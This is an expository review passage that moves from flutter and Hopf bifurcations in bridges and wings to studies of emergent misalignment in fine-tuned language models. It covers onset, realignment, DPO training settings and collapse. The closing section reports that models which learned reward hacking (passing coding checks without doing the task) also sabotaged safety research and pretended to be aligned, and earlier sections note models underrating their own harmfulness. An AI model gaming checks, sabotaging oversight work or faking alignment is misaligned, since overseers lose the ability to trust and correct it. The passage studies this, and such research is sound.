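The same balance shows the effect of extra damping if the structure's own spring and damper are linear and the oscillation is nearly sinusoidal. The effective slope then depends only on the ratio of the body's velocity to the wind speed. The Hopf point is at a wind speed of 2r/p divided by the slope for small motions, and the fold is at 2r/p divided by the largest slope at any amplitude. Doubling the damping r therefore doubles both speeds. The structure is safe in stronger winds, but the onset is still sudden and the bistable range is twice as wide.

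### What the Tacoma Narrows calculations establish

The best-known bridge failure of this kind is the collapse of the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940. Its deck had been oscillating vertically, then suddenly began to twist violently. The suddenness alone does not show that the twisting was hard flutter (a subcritical Hopf bifurcation).

*Structural instability of nonlinear plates modelling suspension bridges* (2015) models the deck as a plate with the dimensions and stiffness of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. It examines the 14 lowest modes of vertical oscillation, which are the simplest wave patterns the deck can form along its length. In each mode, a small initial twist stays small if the energy of the vertical oscillation is below a threshold, but may suddenly widen if the energy is above it. Different starting states with the same total energy gave the same result.

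This may explain why the deck could oscillate vertically for some time before it twisted. It does not show whether the onset is soft or hard, however, because the threshold is an amount of energy in the vertical motion, not a wind speed. Classifying the onset would require tracking the twisting amplitude as the wind rises past the critical speed and falls again. *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges* connects the energy threshold to wind speed by proposing that the deck reaches its critical energy at the flutter speed. It extends the idea to footbridges, where a critical number of pedestrians replaces the flutter speed. The connection is plausible, but even if correct, it does not establish whether the oscillation would stop at the same wind speed at which it began.

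### Changing the type by design

The spring that resists pitching can determine whether flutter begins gradually or suddenly. *An analytical and experimental investigation into limit-cycle oscillations of an aeroelastic system* (2013) reports a wing section whose flutter began gradually, both in the experiment and in a calculation using the spring's measured properties. Lee and colleagues took the equations for their simulated wing from that study, but their different constants make the onset sudden.

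The constants suggest how this happens. In the simulated wing, the moment with which the spring resists a pitch angle α is, in newton-metres and radians,

```
54.1 α + 752 α² + 5007 α³
```

The cubic term stiffens the spring. The quadratic term stiffens it in one direction and softens it in the other, with a net softening over a full swing. For an oscillator with this spring alone, a standard approximation shows that the softening outweighs the stiffening at moderate amplitudes if 10 times the square of the quadratic coefficient exceeds 9 times the product of the linear and cubic coefficients. Here these quantities are about 5.7 million and 2.4 million, respectively.

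As the wing begins to pitch more widely, its pitch frequency therefore falls towards the lower heave frequency. This probably makes flutter easier to sustain, which would explain why large oscillations exist below the linear flutter speed. At still larger angles the cubic term dominates, the spring stiffens and the flutter stops growing. On this estimate, reducing the quadratic coefficient by about a third would make the onset gradual. McGurk and colleagues obtained considerably smaller values for both nonlinear coefficients, but the reduction needed with their values is also about a third. A designer would still have to confirm the change with a calculation for the whole wing.

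If the spring can't be changed, engineers can add a vibration absorber, a small mass attached to the structure by its own spring and damper. In *Suppression of Limit Cycle Oscillations using the Nonlinear Tuned Vibration Absorber*, Habib and Kerschen (2016) choose the mathematical form of the absorber's spring to suit the structure instead of fixing it in advance, and use stability and bifurcation analysis to find the absorber's properties.

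The formula for the first Lyapunov coefficient gives the condition such an absorber has to meet. If none of the springs and dampers has a quadratic term, the coefficient is a sum to which each cubic term contributes in proportion to its strength. The absorber's cubic term must then contribute a negative amount larger in magnitude than the positive total of the others. Whether this requires a stiffening or a softening spring depends on how the absorber moves relative to the structure.

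Adjusting the cubic term does not move the Hopf point, so a designer can use the absorber's mass, linear stiffness and damping to raise the critical speed, and its cubic stiffness to make the onset gradual. An absorber can be useful even if the bifurcation stays subcritical. In the amplitude equation fitted to the Bristol wing, halving the coefficient a alone would shrink the bistable range from 3.0 to 0.75 metres per second.

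Habib and Kerschen tested their design numerically on a Van der Pol–Duffing oscillator, a standard equation that combines self-excitation with a cubic spring. The results are evidence that the principle works, but they don't show that it would work with the imprecise springs and changing conditions of a real wing. Designers can also include the coefficient in a computer search for a better structure. *Adjoint-based Hopf-bifurcation Instability Suppression via First Lyapunov Coefficient* (2025) does this with the adjoint method, which efficiently calculates how one result depends on many design variables.

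As with some of the trailers, a negative coefficient does not rule out all large oscillations. *Isolated large amplitude periodic motions of towed rigid wheels* (2007) studies shimmy, the rapid side-to-side swinging of a towed wheel. In its model, unlike in the galloping model, more damping changes the onset from subcritical to supercritical. But the model also has large oscillations on a separate closed curve, called an isola, which does not connect to the equilibrium at any speed. For some values of the constants, straight rolling is stable at every towing speed, so there is no Hopf point, but over a range of speeds a hard enough knock could still set the wheel swinging.

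## Language models fine-tuned into misalignment and back

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can start to give harmful answers on many subjects after training on bad examples from just one subject. Nothing in the model oscillates, so the mechanism of a Hopf bifurcation doesn't apply. But both types of onset also occur in systems that never oscillate, such as a ruler pressed from both ends, so we can still ask whether the harmful behaviour sets in gradually or suddenly, and whether it stops when its cause is removed.

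### Insecure code and harmful answers

Developers adapt a finished model to a task by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, to bring its answers closer to the examples.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They did not find it in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

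The effect is less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that in the original experiment 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions chosen afterwards because they had shown interesting behaviour, but only 6% were on 48 questions chosen in advance. Many later studies use the eight. Schreiber and Goldstein instead wrote 240 unfinished sentences and compared how models completed them after training on insecure and on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of two training runs. Three more did so in one run. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12, but many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, which are closely related to that advice.

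Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that the change can be abrupt. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged, and reduced the add-on to the smallest possible size. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the add-on learned to produce misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and the transition was visible in both the add-on's weights and the model's answers.

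### Training time and control parameters

Misalignment can change abruptly during a training run even if its onset is gradual. With the heated tube, the experimenters set the heater power, waited, and recorded where the tube settled. In a training run, the developers choose the data and other settings at the start, and then the weights change step by step. The number of steps therefore measures time, and a plot of misalignment against steps shows the path from one state to another.

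In the amplitude equation for gradual onset, with μ = 0.04 and a = −1, the oscillation settles at an amplitude of 0.2. If it starts at 0.000001, it takes about 248 units of time to reach 0.02, a tenth of its final size, and then only 76 more to reach 0.18. An observer would see almost nothing for a long time and then a rapid rise, although this system has no jump or hysteresis at any value of μ.

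In fine-tuning, the control parameter can be the share of harmful examples in the data or any other setting that stays fixed throughout a run. To plot the onset curve, researchers need a separate run for each value, and each run has to last until the model's behaviour stops changing.

A model can seem to have finished learning its task while its other behaviour is only starting to change. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and tested each one. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of its task, writing insecure code, by step 8 of about 40, but its answers to the test sentences were still no worse than those of the model trained on secure code. After that they deteriorated sharply. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* also describes an experiment by Arnold and Lörch in which behaviour changed well after the weight updates had peaked.

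The timing also varied between two runs of Qwen3-235B that differed only in their random seed. The last copy without significant misalignment came at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. A step number from one run is therefore a poor guide to when the next model will change.

Schreiber and Goldstein also changed a setting that stays fixed during a run, the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each step. When they reduced it to 3% of the default for GPT-4o, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. This doesn't give a point on a curve of onset either, because a lower learning rate moves the weights less in the same number of steps, so the run may just have ended earlier on the same path.

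A fine-tuned model also differs from the physical systems because it keeps its behaviour when training ends and its weights stop changing. A tube falls silent when the heater is off, and an oscillating wing comes to rest in still air. The model's persistence after training is therefore not evidence for or against two stable states. To reverse the control parameter, researchers have to continue training the model with fewer harmful examples.

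### Raising the share of harmful examples

Several teams have varied the share of harmful examples from run to run. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. They kept the total at 6,000 examples, which matters because a larger dataset usually means longer training. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the coding answers were insecure, but 25% was enough when the incorrect answers were subtly wrong health advice.

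The model's internal activity changed well before its misalignment score rose. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, seems to control much of the misalignment. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. This feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

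An early internal change would fit either gradual or sudden onset, because a small drift can precede a jump. A ruler with a slight bias to one side, for example, bends a little before it snaps. Deciding between the two would require testing closely spaced shares around the point where the answers change, which Wang and colleagues place only somewhere between 25% and 75%.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested five shares of incorrect data between 10% and 90%, again with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples, and trained three models for each mixture. Moral misalignment became noticeable only above 75% incorrect data for finance, health and legal advice, and did not appear at all for code. The curve for advice is clearly not a straight line, but no share between 75% and 90% was tested, so it could contain a jump or just a steep slope. The models also always gave their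 most likely answer, which hides misaligned answers that occur only occasionally.

The study is hard to rely on because its results section and conclusion give conflicting summaries of the data. The results section describes the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data as insignificant, both for performance on the task and for moral alignment. According to the conclusion, even 10% causes a dramatic drop in performance and safety.

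Dubiński and colleagues produced the most detailed curve by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in shares from 0% to 100%. They asked the usual eight questions both plainly and with an instruction to answer as a Python string, which resembles the format of the training data.

| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, with the coding instruction |
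|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, the shape of the misalignment curve depends on which questions the researchers ask. With the coding instruction, most of the rise happens below 20% insecure code. When the same models are asked plain questions, misalignment barely changes up to 90%, and the misalignment found by Betley and colleagues appears only when nearly all the data is insecure code.

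The type of harmless data probably matters too. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, and nothing in a request indicated which kind to write. They found some misalignment at 75% insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with chats and found almost no misalignment on plain questions at 90% insecure code. A model could fit all of their data by writing insecure code and being helpful otherwise, and the plain test questions look like chat.

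Dubiński and colleagues tested this idea with 6,000 recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. A GPT-4o model trained on recipes of which 20% were poisonous gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

With the coding instruction, the average rate of misalignment across several questions rose steadily with the share of insecure code. For some questions, however, misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share, and for others it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. To check that this was not chance, the researchers trained six models at each of three shares, and the uncertainty ranges at the peak and the trough did not overlap. Such a decline fits neither type of onset, because in the amplitude equation a stronger drive never makes the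 settled oscillation smaller.

The clearest report of a jump comes from a much smaller model, GPT-2. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained one version of it to agree with users' false statements and had it write lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a second version, which had learned to correct such statements, on between 100 and 8,000 of these lists. With about 250 lists, the second version agreed with false statements about 94% of the time, more than 50 percentage points above its earlier rate. Adding more lists changed the rate by only about 10 points either way. On general tests of alignment, models trained on lists from the original GPT-2 performed much like the original, while models trained on the first version's lists did worse.

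But the jump occurs between the two smallest datasets, which have 100 and 250 lists, and no sizes in between were tested. More lists normally mean more training steps, so the apparent threshold may partly reflect the number of steps the model needs to change. The experiment would be more informative if the number of examples were fixed and only the share of lists from the misaligned model varied.

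Every run in these experiments with different shares started from a model that was not yet misaligned, so the curves could show how steep the onset is, but not whether there is hysteresis.

### How scoring can create a jump

In most of these studies, a second language model grades each answer, and the researchers count the answers on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. Such a count can make a steady change look abrupt. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo suggested more generally that many sudden gains in language models' abilities came from the choice of measure.

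Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 (misaligned) to 100 (aligned), and anything below 30 counts as misaligned. If the scores scatter around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the count changes as follows:

| Average score | Answers counted as misaligned |
|---|---|
| 90 | practically none |
| 70 | 0.003% |
| 50 | 2.3% |
| 40 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 20 | 84% |

If the average fell from 90 to 50, the count would barely change, but a further fall to 20 would raise the count by more than 80 percentage points. A researcher who saw only the right-hand column could easily conclude that the model had suddenly changed.

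Real scores may not scatter like this. If a model gives mostly harmless answers and a few extremely harmful ones, with little in between, the average and the count change together and the position of the threshold hardly matters. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a partial check, in which moving the threshold from 50 to 90 changed the rates of misalignment but not the pattern before and after fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the models changed, but it doesn't show whether they changed smoothly, because it compares them only before and after fine-tuning.

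Studies that average the scores without applying a threshold have found both smooth and abrupt changes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) plotted average scores against training loss, which measures how far a model's answers differ from the training examples. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuations but no general jump.

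Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, after every second training step and scored each answer for malice from 0 to 100. With strongly misleading medical data, the average score began to rise between steps 14 and 16 and reached 47 by step 20. Invented facts increased even earlier, from step 2. The sharp decline in DeepSeek-V3.1 also appeared in average scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures shifted in the same period of training while the loss fell smoothly, but it studied how small models learn to form words, not misalignment.

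Thresholds can therefore exaggerate a jump, but they don't explain all of the abrupt changes. The rest occur over the course of training, and even a system with gradual onset can change abruptly over time. A plot of average scores against closely spaced shares of harmful data, with each score measured after the behaviour had settled, would be much better evidence of sudden onset.

### Bad advice, good advice, bad advice

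Sudden onset would matter most if it made the change hard to undo. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct into misalignment and back to see how far it returned. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer from Turner and colleagues and a safe one written by GPT-4o.

The team trained each model in three phases. Some models were trained on bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again, and others on the reverse. The team used two sizes of LoRA add-on, the minimal one from the earlier experiment and a much larger one that acts throughout the model. At regular intervals, they asked the model each of the eight standard questions 50 times. An answer counted as misaligned if the judge, GPT-4o mini, gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. With 400 answers, a measured rate of 10% is uncertain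 by about 3 percentage points either way, so small fluctuations between tests mean little.

Misalignment rose steeply as soon as the training on bad advice began. In the next phase, it fell within about 40 good examples, less than 1% of that phase. At first, the realigned models seemed immune to the bad advice, because their answers stayed aligned when the team trained them on it again. Such immunity would have been a case of path dependence, since the same advice had misaligned the original model.

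The team then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they shortened the safe answers to about the same length and repeated the training, the realigned models could be misaligned again, so the immunity had come from the length of the safe answers rather than their safety. The results were similar with bad medical advice.

The control's effect on the speed of realignment is less clear. In the abstract, Rao and colleagues write that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length. In the results section, they say instead that realigned models could be misaligned again, and the caption of the relevant figure still refers to realignment soon after the data had been adjusted. In the discussion, they blame length for the near-immediate realignment but also report repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment after the control.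 They give no new number of examples to compare with the original 40. On any of these readings the immunity was an artefact, but we can't tell how fast the models realign when the answers have equal lengths.

Other surface features of the data also have large effects. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, and the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Researchers comparing two phases of training therefore have to match format as well as length before attributing a difference to the order of the phases.

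Rao and colleagues also looked for the abrupt internal transition that Turner and colleagues had reported. They compared the add-on's weights at a given step with those five steps before and five steps after, and calculated whether the path between them had turned. In the first phase, the path turned sharply around step 200, but the turn did not coincide with the onset of misalignment or recur in the later phases. This weakens the case for a general internal transition but doesn't refute the original report, because the new experiments used one model and mainly one dataset.

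### How quickly the answers improve

Wang and colleagues had found that a different model returned to alignment quickly. They misaligned GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, or roughly 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned after the same number of steps.

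On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour decreased, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from another subject therefore seem to stop the misalignment from spreading without fully removing the tendency that caused it.

Training on good examples alone sets the control parameter, the share of harmful data, to zero. The near-complete return to alignment shows that the misalignment measured by these questions does not last at that setting. If there is a fold point, lowering the share to zero passes it. But the experiment does not test any share between zero and 100%, where a bistable range would be. Finding one would require training an aligned and a misaligned model on the same intermediate mixture and checking whether they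 end up behaving differently.

A fast return doesn't necessarily mean that the misaligned state was only weakly stable, either. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a priming effect, in which a model relearns aligned behaviour much faster than it first learned it, even if later fine-tuning has weakened that behaviour. GPT-4o had extensive safety training before it was fine-tuned on insecure code. The 120 examples may have been enough because they revived something left over from that earlier training.

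A study of GPT-4.1 found a much less complete return. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, used the full GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. They misaligned some with 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others with 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then trained each on the same number of correct answers or secure pieces of code. They scored the models' harmfulness from 0 to 1 on 320 provocative prompts:

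| Models | Original | Misaligned | Realigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, average of three sizes | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Code, average of three sizes | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

On average, less than half of the increase went away. The full trivia model recovered most, with its score falling from 0.80 to 0.18. The nano code model didn't recover. Its score went from 0.21 to 0.23, a difference too small to show that the good examples made it worse.

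This result differs from that of Wang and colleagues partly because the two groups measured misbehaviour differently. Vaugrante and colleagues asked for ten answers to each prompt and kept only the most harmful one. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, the worst of ten is harmful about 40% of the time. This method finds rare misbehaviour that an average would almost hide, but it also makes a small amount of remaining misbehaviour look large. Their prompts also invited abuse and stereotypes, whereas many of the prompts Wang and colleagues used were innocent, such as a remark about being bored.

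Vaugrante and colleagues also asked the models to rate themselves. The ratings broadly followed the changes in behaviour, which the researchers take as a sign that a model can give useful information about its own safety. After realignment, however, the trivia models' average rating of their own harmfulness fell to 0.14, while their measured harmfulness was still 0.43. A developer who relied on these self-ratings would have missed much of the remaining harmfulness.

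### What remains after realignment

Some of the remaining misbehaviour appears only under particular conditions. Dubiński and colleagues further trained models that had been fine-tuned only on insecure code, using up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The GPT-4o models then gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding instruction, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, and the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave none.

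This trace is small. Three trained models each answered eight questions 100 times, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400. The same instruction produced 22.3% in models trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code. Similar results with another set of harmless examples, and with DeepSeek-V3.1, make coincidence unlikely. Even such a low rate could matter for a chatbot that answers millions of questions if many users' requests resembled the old training data.

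Li and colleagues offer a likely reason why the coding instruction brings the misalignment back. They compared the original model's internal activity on test questions with its activity on the harmful training examples. The closer the two were, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. An instruction to answer in the format of the training data presumably moves a harmless question closer to that data.

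A trace of this kind is different from bistability. With the same weights, the fine-tuned model gives a harmless answer to one version of a question and sometimes a harmful answer to another. The order of the two versions makes no difference if each starts a new conversation. The model has learned a different response to each kind of prompt rather than settling into one of two states. A test that uses only plain questions can therefore make the return to alignment look complete.

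*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with the same rate of misalignment on the eight standard questions can be misaligned in entirely different ways. Even if a model's rate returns to its earlier value, its weights and its behaviour outside those questions may still be different.

Repeated training has larger lasting effects. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports five rounds in which Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, learned unsafe answers and then safe ones. Both halves of each round used the same dataset, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The model's safety scores swung most at first. In later rounds, both the unsafe and the safe training had weaker effects, until the scores converged.

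This is path dependence, because the effect of the same training depended on how many rounds came before it. Hysteresis alone would not produce this. A tube whose heater power is repeatedly raised and lowered switches at about the same two powers each time. In the language model, the difference between the two ends of the cycle shrank from round to round, so something else must have changed, much as the availability of potassium channels slowly changed in the interneurons. One candidate is loss of plasticity, the tendency of neural networks to adapt less readily after a lot of training. Rao and colleagues had set out to look for this in their own back-and-forth experiment.

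## Training pressure that is raised and then removed

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained a language model at one setting, then lowered the setting and reported hysteresis. The final model differed from one trained at the lower setting throughout, but that is path dependence, which doesn't require two stable states.

### What β controls

The setting, β, belongs to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate model to score answers. DPO compares the model with a reference model, usually a copy made before this training began. If g is the amount by which training has widened the gap between the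 log-probabilities of the better and the worse answer, the training loss for each pair is

```
loss = −ln σ(βg)        σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))
```

The loss falls as g grows, at a rate of β/2 when g is zero. When βg reaches 4, the rate is less than 4% of its value at g = 0. This happens at g = 40 with β = 0.1 and at g = 400 with β = 0.01, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference before the rate becomes this small. This agrees with the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues, in which β multiplies a penalty for departing from the reference model.

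Pollanen interprets β in the opposite way, treating a larger value as stronger "alignment pressure" because β multiplies the preference term in the loss. That would hold early in training for an optimizer whose steps are proportional to the slope of the loss, but Pollanen used AdamW, which divides its steps by the recent size of the slopes and so largely cancels a constant factor.

Pollanen's figures also seem to fit the original reading better. In one model, the final preference margin was 1.4 at β = 0.0005 and 8.3 at β = 0.1. If this margin is βg, as Rafailov and colleagues define it, g was about 2,800 at β = 0.0005 and 83 at β = 0.1. Lowering β may therefore have loosened the model's tie to the reference rather than removed pressure. A test for hysteresis can still use β, because it only needs to reach the same value of β by different routes.

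### Thirteen settings and three models

Pollanen tested 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1 on three open models with about 7 billion weights: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. At each value, he trained a fresh copy of each model for 200 steps. β is therefore a control parameter in the same sense as heater power, although 200 steps may not be enough for a model to settle.

Fourteen short tests covered logic, arithmetic, output format, resistance to false claims and negated questions. A positive score means that the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, after a correction for length. Mistral-7B changed most sharply, and its logic score was positive only in a narrow band:

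| β | Logic score of Mistral-7B |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 |

Such a band could have a threshold at each end, like the range of currents in which the model axon fires. But each score comes from a single run, and when Pollanen trained five models at β = 0.006 that differed only in their random seed, their logic scores had a standard deviation of about 0.13. So the sign changes between 0.008 and 0.020 could easily be chance, though the lower scores at both ends of the range are harder to explain that way.

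The average change in the preference margin from one training step to the next also fell abruptly, by 37% between β = 0.008 and 0.009. Pollanen takes this drop as a sign of a boundary, but the average measures how unsteady the training was rather than which state the model reached.

In LLaMA-2-7B, the scores for format and for resisting false claims changed with β, but the logic score stayed negative, even when Pollanen varied the learning rate 20-fold at three values of β. The logic score was also lower where the preference margin was higher (correlation −0.91), so a developer who chose β by the margin would tend to pick a model with weaker logic. In Qwen-1.5-7B, the scores changed smoothly.

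### The reversal test

For the reversal test, Pollanen trained Mistral-7B along two routes to β = 0.01, with five random seeds for each:

| Route | Logic | Format | Resistance to false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps at 0.01 | +0.29 | −0.76 | −0.75 |
| 200 steps at 0.02, then 200 at 0.01 | −0.12 | −1.02 | −1.71 |

The difference in logic has a p-value of 0.032 in a paired t-test and 0.0625 in a Wilcoxon test, which uses only the ranks and signs of the differences. With five pairs, 0.0625 is the lowest two-sided p-value a Wilcoxon test can give, and it occurs only when all five differences have the same sign. Logic therefore dropped in every pair, but the size of the drop is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 0.06 to 0.76 from the t-test. The p-values for format and false claims are 0.021 and 0.109. After a standard correction for three comparisons, none of the differences is significant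 at the 5% level.

The scores also vary between runs at the same setting. In the sweep, the run at β = 0.01 scored +0.04 for logic and +1.25 for resisting false claims, while the five runs at that setting here averaged +0.29 and −0.75. The logic score averages only three tests, which scored +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62 in the sweep, so a change in one test could move the average from positive to negative.

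Pollanen concludes that training at a higher β causes losses that persist after β is reduced, and compares this to metal hardening when bent. But the second route also involved twice as much training, and Pollanen reports no run of 400 steps at 0.01. The extra 200 steps might have lowered the logic score whatever the β. Pollanen also reports no five-seed score after the first 200 steps at 0.02, which would show whether the loss had already occurred by then.

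It is also unclear whether the second phase kept the original reference model. If it used the first-phase model as its reference instead, the two routes ended with the same β but different training objectives. One pair of routes is also too few to plot a curve for rising β and compare it with one for falling β.

### Path dependence without two stable states

Pollanen argues that the different scores can't be an artefact of the measure, because both routes ended at the same β and were evaluated the same way. The scores suggest that the final weights differed, but weights can differ for several reasons, most of which don't involve bistability.

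Slow relaxation can look like hysteresis. Suppose the effect of the phase at 0.02 fades exponentially, with a time constant of 400 steps. After 200 steps at 0.01, 61% of the effect would remain, but after 2,000 steps less than 1% would. An experimenter who stopped at 200 steps would see a difference between the routes even though both lead to the same final state. DPO may be especially prone to this because its loss keeps falling as g grows. If the pairs are always marked the same way, the gradient shrinks as g grows but never reaches zero, so training doesn't settle at any value of g.

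Another possible explanation is loss of plasticity, which Pollanen mentions as a related finding. If 200 steps of any training make the network less able to adapt, the second phase of the longer route will change it less than the same training would change a fresh model. The outcome would then depend on how much training came before, not on whether β had been higher.

A network can also have many equally good weight settings. Suppose training requires only that two weights x and y add up to 1. Gradient descent changes both by the same amount, so a model that starts at (0, 0) stops at (0.5, 0.5). If an earlier phase has moved it to (2, 0), it stops at (1.5, −0.5). Both settings meet the requirement, but a test that measures x − y gives 0 for the first and 2 for the second, and further training doesn't reduce this difference. This differs from bistability, where a small push away from either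 stable state dies out. Here every point on the line x + y = 1 is equally good, so a small push along the line moves the model permanently.

More runs could separate these explanations:

| Further training | Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 400 steps at 0.01 from the start | logic also falls to about −0.12 | amount of training, for example through loss of plasticity |
| many more steps at 0.01 after both routes | the scores converge | slow relaxation |
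| 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps at 0.02, then many at 0.01 | the final scores form a graded series | many equally good settings |
| the same | the final scores fall into two separate groups | two stable states |

The run of 400 steps at 0.01 should come first because it takes the least compute. If its logic score stayed near +0.29, the higher β would be a much more likely cause, and the longer runs would be worth doing.

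Changing a setting during training doesn't always have a lasting effect. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) describes networks that reconstruct images of flames from laser measurements. Halfway through training, the researchers changed a setting called γ to 10⁻⁸, from 10⁻¹⁰ in some networks and from 10⁻⁶ in others, with ten networks for each condition. Both groups quickly began to follow the same path as networks trained at 10⁻⁸ from the start. These networks do a very different job from a language model, but this experiment, unlike Pollanen's, approached the final value from above and below.

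### Training that does have two stable states

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) found much better evidence of bistability in language model training. They studied a method that doesn't require known correct answers. The model answers each question several times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. The model tends to collapse, giving the same answer every time. To prevent this, developers can add an exploration term that keeps the answers varied. The control parameter is the strength of this term, c.

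In the simplest version of their theory, a question has n possible answers, and exploration pulls the model towards giving all of them equally often. The even spread is stable if c is above 1/n. States in which one answer leads with a share M, while the others are equally rare, satisfy

```
c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)
```

These states are stable if M is above one half and unstable if it is below. With ten answers and c = 0.2, the equation gives M = 0.235 and M = 0.765. A model whose leading answer starts with less than 23.5% returns to the even spread, and one that starts with more ends at 76.5%. The unstable state separates the two basins of attraction, as in the amplitude equation for sudden onset. Varied answers collapse once c falls below 0.1, but c has to rise above 0.278 to undo the collapse.

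Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, using 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Because they sampled answers in groups of 16, the predicted thresholds were slightly lower, at 0.0875 and 0.243. They started from a collapsed model and raised c slowly over 900 steps. In four runs with different seeds, the answers varied again at 0.243 or within one evaluation of it. At fixed values of c, the collapse ended earlier than predicted, perhaps because all the questions share the same weights.

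They also tried encouraging exploration with a bonus for rare answers. At some bonus strengths, models that started with varied answers kept them, while models that started collapsed stayed collapsed. These models were trained with the same setting and differed only in their starting state, a comparison the DPO experiment lacked.

However, bistability depended on details of the algorithm. In a small test network, scaling the rewards but not the exploration term removed the bistability, and both kinds of start ended in nearly the same state. The results also concern the variety of a model's answers, so they don't establish that misalignment or a loss of logic behaves the same way.

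### Misalignment that comes with reward hacking

Reinforcement learning can also produce broad misalignment without harmful examples in the training data. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before the tests run.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied this in coding tasks from the company's own training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises their finding that models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned.

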